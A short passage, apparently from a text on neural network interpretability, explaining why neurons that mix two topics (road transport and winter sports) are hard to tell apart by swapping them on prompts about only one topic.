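Mixed components would also be hard to detect by swapping. Suppose researchers adapted the method to neurons and compared one that responds only to road transport with one that responds to both road transport and winter sports. The two could be interchangeable on prompts about traffic. They would differ only on prompts about winter sports, which the researchers would have no reason to include unless they already suspected that one of the neurons responded to that topic.
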